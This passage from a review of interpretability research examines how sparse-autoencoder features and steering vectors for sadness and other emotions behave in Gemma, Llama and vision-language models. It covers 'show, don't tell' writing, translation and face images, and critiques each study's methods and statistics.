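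Presa and de Oliveira speculate, without testing it, that assistant training suppresses sadness in one model and boredom in the other. A simpler explanation is that the two emotions are similar, since both are unpleasant and low in energy. A character who stares out of a window all afternoon could be feeling either, and the judges had to pick one. The Llama feature may also have been a mislabeled sadness feature.

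Tests of what activates a sadness feature should include texts about boredom, as well as anger and fear. Anger and fear are both high in energy, so a feature for listlessness would look like a sadness feature if sad texts were compared only with angry and fearful ones.

### From naming an emotion to showing it

Writing teachers often tell students to show an emotion through actions and details instead of naming it. Presa and de Oliveira looked for a feature that makes a model do this. They gave each model 60 scene prompts in three versions: one asked for free narration, one asked the model to avoid clichés, and one asked it to show the emotion without naming it. In each model, one feature increased most from the first version to the third and was not prominent in the second.

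They then steered with that feature on a scene of two people breaking up over dinner. Gemma's steered version opens with the clink of silverware and the hiss of a steamer, and the man pushes away his untouched pasta. It names no emotion. Llama's steered version adds streetlamps and a corner table but still names the mood, with a "melancholy veil" and hearts that "weighed heavy".

The evidence for this effect consists of sample passages. Counting emotion words in a few hundred steered and unsteered scenes would be more convincing, because the unsteered passages already contain plenty of physical detail. In Llama, the feature has a narrow useful range. It works at a strength of 4.5, but at 7.5 the prose starts to resemble an academic paper.

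If the effect holds up, it could help researchers test sadness features. They could steer with the sadness feature and the showing feature together and check whether readers still find the text sad. A sadness feature that only inserts words such as "sorrow" should lose most of its effect, while one that changes what happens in the scene should keep it.

Presa and de Oliveira combined features in this way for adoration in Llama. In separate yes-or-no questions, a mixture of a romance feature, a reverent feature and the showing feature got 12 of 15 votes for adoration and 3 of 15 for joy. Without the showing feature, the votes for joy rose to 8. Similar mixtures mostly failed in Gemma, where the combined steering was often strong enough to make the text incoherent.

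### Translation as a change of nearly every word

Translating a text changes nearly every word but should preserve the meaning, so it works as an extreme paraphrase. A feature for the English string "sad" should be inactive on the French "triste". A feature that is active on both can still track a family of sadness words across languages rather than the concept, as the Gemma feature that promotes "sedih" and "Trauer" may do. A stricter test would translate a text without emotion words, such as "Il a mis deux assiettes, puis il en a rangé une" ("He set out two plates, then put one away").

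Presa and de Oliveira tested writing by steering with each of the twelve features while the model answered prompts in English, French, Spanish or German, with two texts per language. The judges received their instructions in the same language. The table shows the hits for sadness and two other Llama features.

| Feature | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sadness | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
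| Llama, sadness | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Llama, satisfaction | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama, horror | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Gemma scores better for sadness, but its texts are weaker evidence. One response to a French prompt begins "Nous avons perdu la perte de la perte. Le décès of a friend" and continues in English. The judges recognized sadness, but the feature seems to have made the model more likely to use English words. The whole passage is also about a death, so the feature might produce talk of loss more than sadness.

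Llama kept writing in the language of the prompt. The researchers measured what share of common function words, such as articles and pronouns, came from the prompt's language rather than English. For the sadness feature, the share was 1.00 in French and Spanish and 0.88 in German. A feature that only made English sad words more likely could not make the text sad without switching to English, so the sadness feature's effect must be at least partly independent of language.

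The tokens a feature promotes don't reliably predict whether its effect carries over to other languages. The horror and satisfaction features both promote English word endings, but the horror feature fails completely outside English, while the satisfaction feature works in French and Spanish.

With eight texts per feature, only large differences mean much. If Llama's sadness feature succeeded half the time, it would score at least seven out of eight in about 3.5 percent of tests. Presa and de Oliveira describe nine Llama features as unanimous across the four languages, but only five are unanimous in their results, and sadness is not one of them.

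The logit lens is also harder to use in other languages. Gemma splits "tristesse", the French word for sadness, into "trist" and "esse", so a search for features that promote whole emotion words will miss it. The absence of French words from a feature's list of promoted tokens therefore doesn't show that the feature is specific to English.

These experiments test only how single sadness features affect a model's writing, so they don't show whether Llama's feature 86564 activates when the model reads someone else's French description of a grieving character. Karne's study of English and Russian paraphrases tested activation on text the model reads, but only for other features.

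### Emotion spaces in English and Chinese

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how large combinations of features activate in two languages. They chose 26 emotions, including sadness, and took related words from databases of the first words people think of when given a cue. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose SAE features most resembled those of the emotion's name. Every feature active on any of these words became part of that emotion's set, and they call the 26 sets together an emotion space.

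These sets are very broad. In layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of 16,384 features, the English set for an emotion has about 1,280 features on average. The whole English space has 8,249 features and the Chinese one has 7,947, each about half of the SAE. They share 5,662 features, about 40 percent more than the roughly 4,000 that two random sets of these sizes would share. The procedure does not remove features that respond to all short words or all nouns, and these could account for much of the excess.

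Wu and colleagues then tested whether the features predict how people rate single words for valence and arousal. They had ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. A regression model learned to predict the ratings from the features, and the researchers measured the correlation between predicted and actual ratings on words held out from training. They repeated this for six SAEs in each of two models, Gemma and Llama, with three sets of features:

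- all the features of the SAE;
- only the features shared by the English and Chinese spaces;
- only the features in neither space.

The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and significantly better than the features outside both spaces. Correlations were higher for valence than for arousal, and lower when the regression model was trained on one language and predicted ratings in the other. Wu and colleagues publish the correlations as a bar chart without exact values. They report that every correlation above 0.01 was significant, so a significant correlation can still be very weak.

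They also compressed the features to three dimensions and found that each dimension correlated significantly with valence and arousal. With 7,178 English words, a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant. The compression also used the emotion labels during training. Any method that groups words by emotion will tend to put "grief" far from "joy", so some correlation with valence was likely from the start.

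For sadness features, the larger problem is that the study uses only single words as inputs, so it never tests a situation that conveys sadness without naming it. The study shows that features active on emotional words in one language are often active on emotional words in the other, and that these features together contain information about valence. But it can't separate sadness from other unpleasant emotions, and it doesn't test any feature by itself.

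The steering experiments used smaller combinations, with an average of 40 features per emotion in Gemma and about four in Llama. The models wrote a sentence for each of 400 neutral words, and a classifier scored the sentences for six emotions. The score for the intended emotion rose steadily as the steering got stronger. This rise may mostly reflect emotion words in the sentences, since a classifier of the same general kind did far worse on Keeman's vignettes than on texts with emotion words.

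In a Chinese example, Gemma plays an athlete who has just won in the final moments. The athlete is overjoyed without steering, but feels hollow, sad and lonely when the sadness vector is added, so the vector can produce sadness about an event that involves no loss. But the answer names the emotion, and a vector meant to produce confusion had a similar effect in another example, where a Nobel laureate feels lonely and says that nobody understands their pain. The study is also inconsistent about the source of its vectors. According to the notes on the Chinese examples, they were derived from English, but according to the description of the method, each language had its own. The examples would be evidence of transfer between languages only if the vectors came from English.

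### Sadness vectors from faces

Pictures of faces contain no sad words, so they seem to avoid the problem of wording. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues built emotion vectors from stories and from pictures in three models that can process images. They followed Anthropic's averaging method for six emotions, so their results concern vectors, not single features.

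The logit lens shows that the two kinds of sadness vector promote different tokens. In Ministral-3, the story vector most strongly promotes "lonely", "loneliness", "triste" and "ghosts", while the vector from photographs of faces promotes "tears", "crying" and "tear". The other two models show much the same split, with many of the tokens in Chinese. A photograph can show tears but not a friend who has moved away, so a vector built from faces promotes words for crying. What a sadness vector represents therefore depends on the material used to build it.

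The matching story and picture vectors also point in fairly different directions, with an average cosine similarity across the six emotions of only 0.15 to 0.31. The relationships among the emotions were more similar between stories and pictures. For three of the four picture collections, a rotation that aligned five of the emotions raised the similarity for the sixth to between 0.29 and 0.53, and shuffled labels gave clearly lower values.

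Xing and colleagues also ranked 3,999 photographs by their similarity to each face vector. Of the 50 photographs most similar to the sadness vector, 82 to 90 percent were labeled "sadness", compared with about 12.5 percent of a random selection. When the researchers assigned every photograph to one of the six emotions, they classified only 47 to 54 percent of the sad faces correctly. As with text features, the strongest examples overstate how reliable the vector is across all cases.

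The face vectors and story vectors point in different directions, but steering with them had similar effects. The researchers added a vector at the positions where the model processes a photograph, then asked how the person felt. In Qwen3-VL, the face vectors made the matching answer about 140 times as likely, averaged over six emotions. The effect for sadness alone may be larger or smaller.

The answers were emotion words such as "sad" and "angry", so a vector that mainly promotes the word "sad" could produce the same result. Asking whether the person is crying or has lost someone would show whether the sadness vector changes more than the choice of emotion word.
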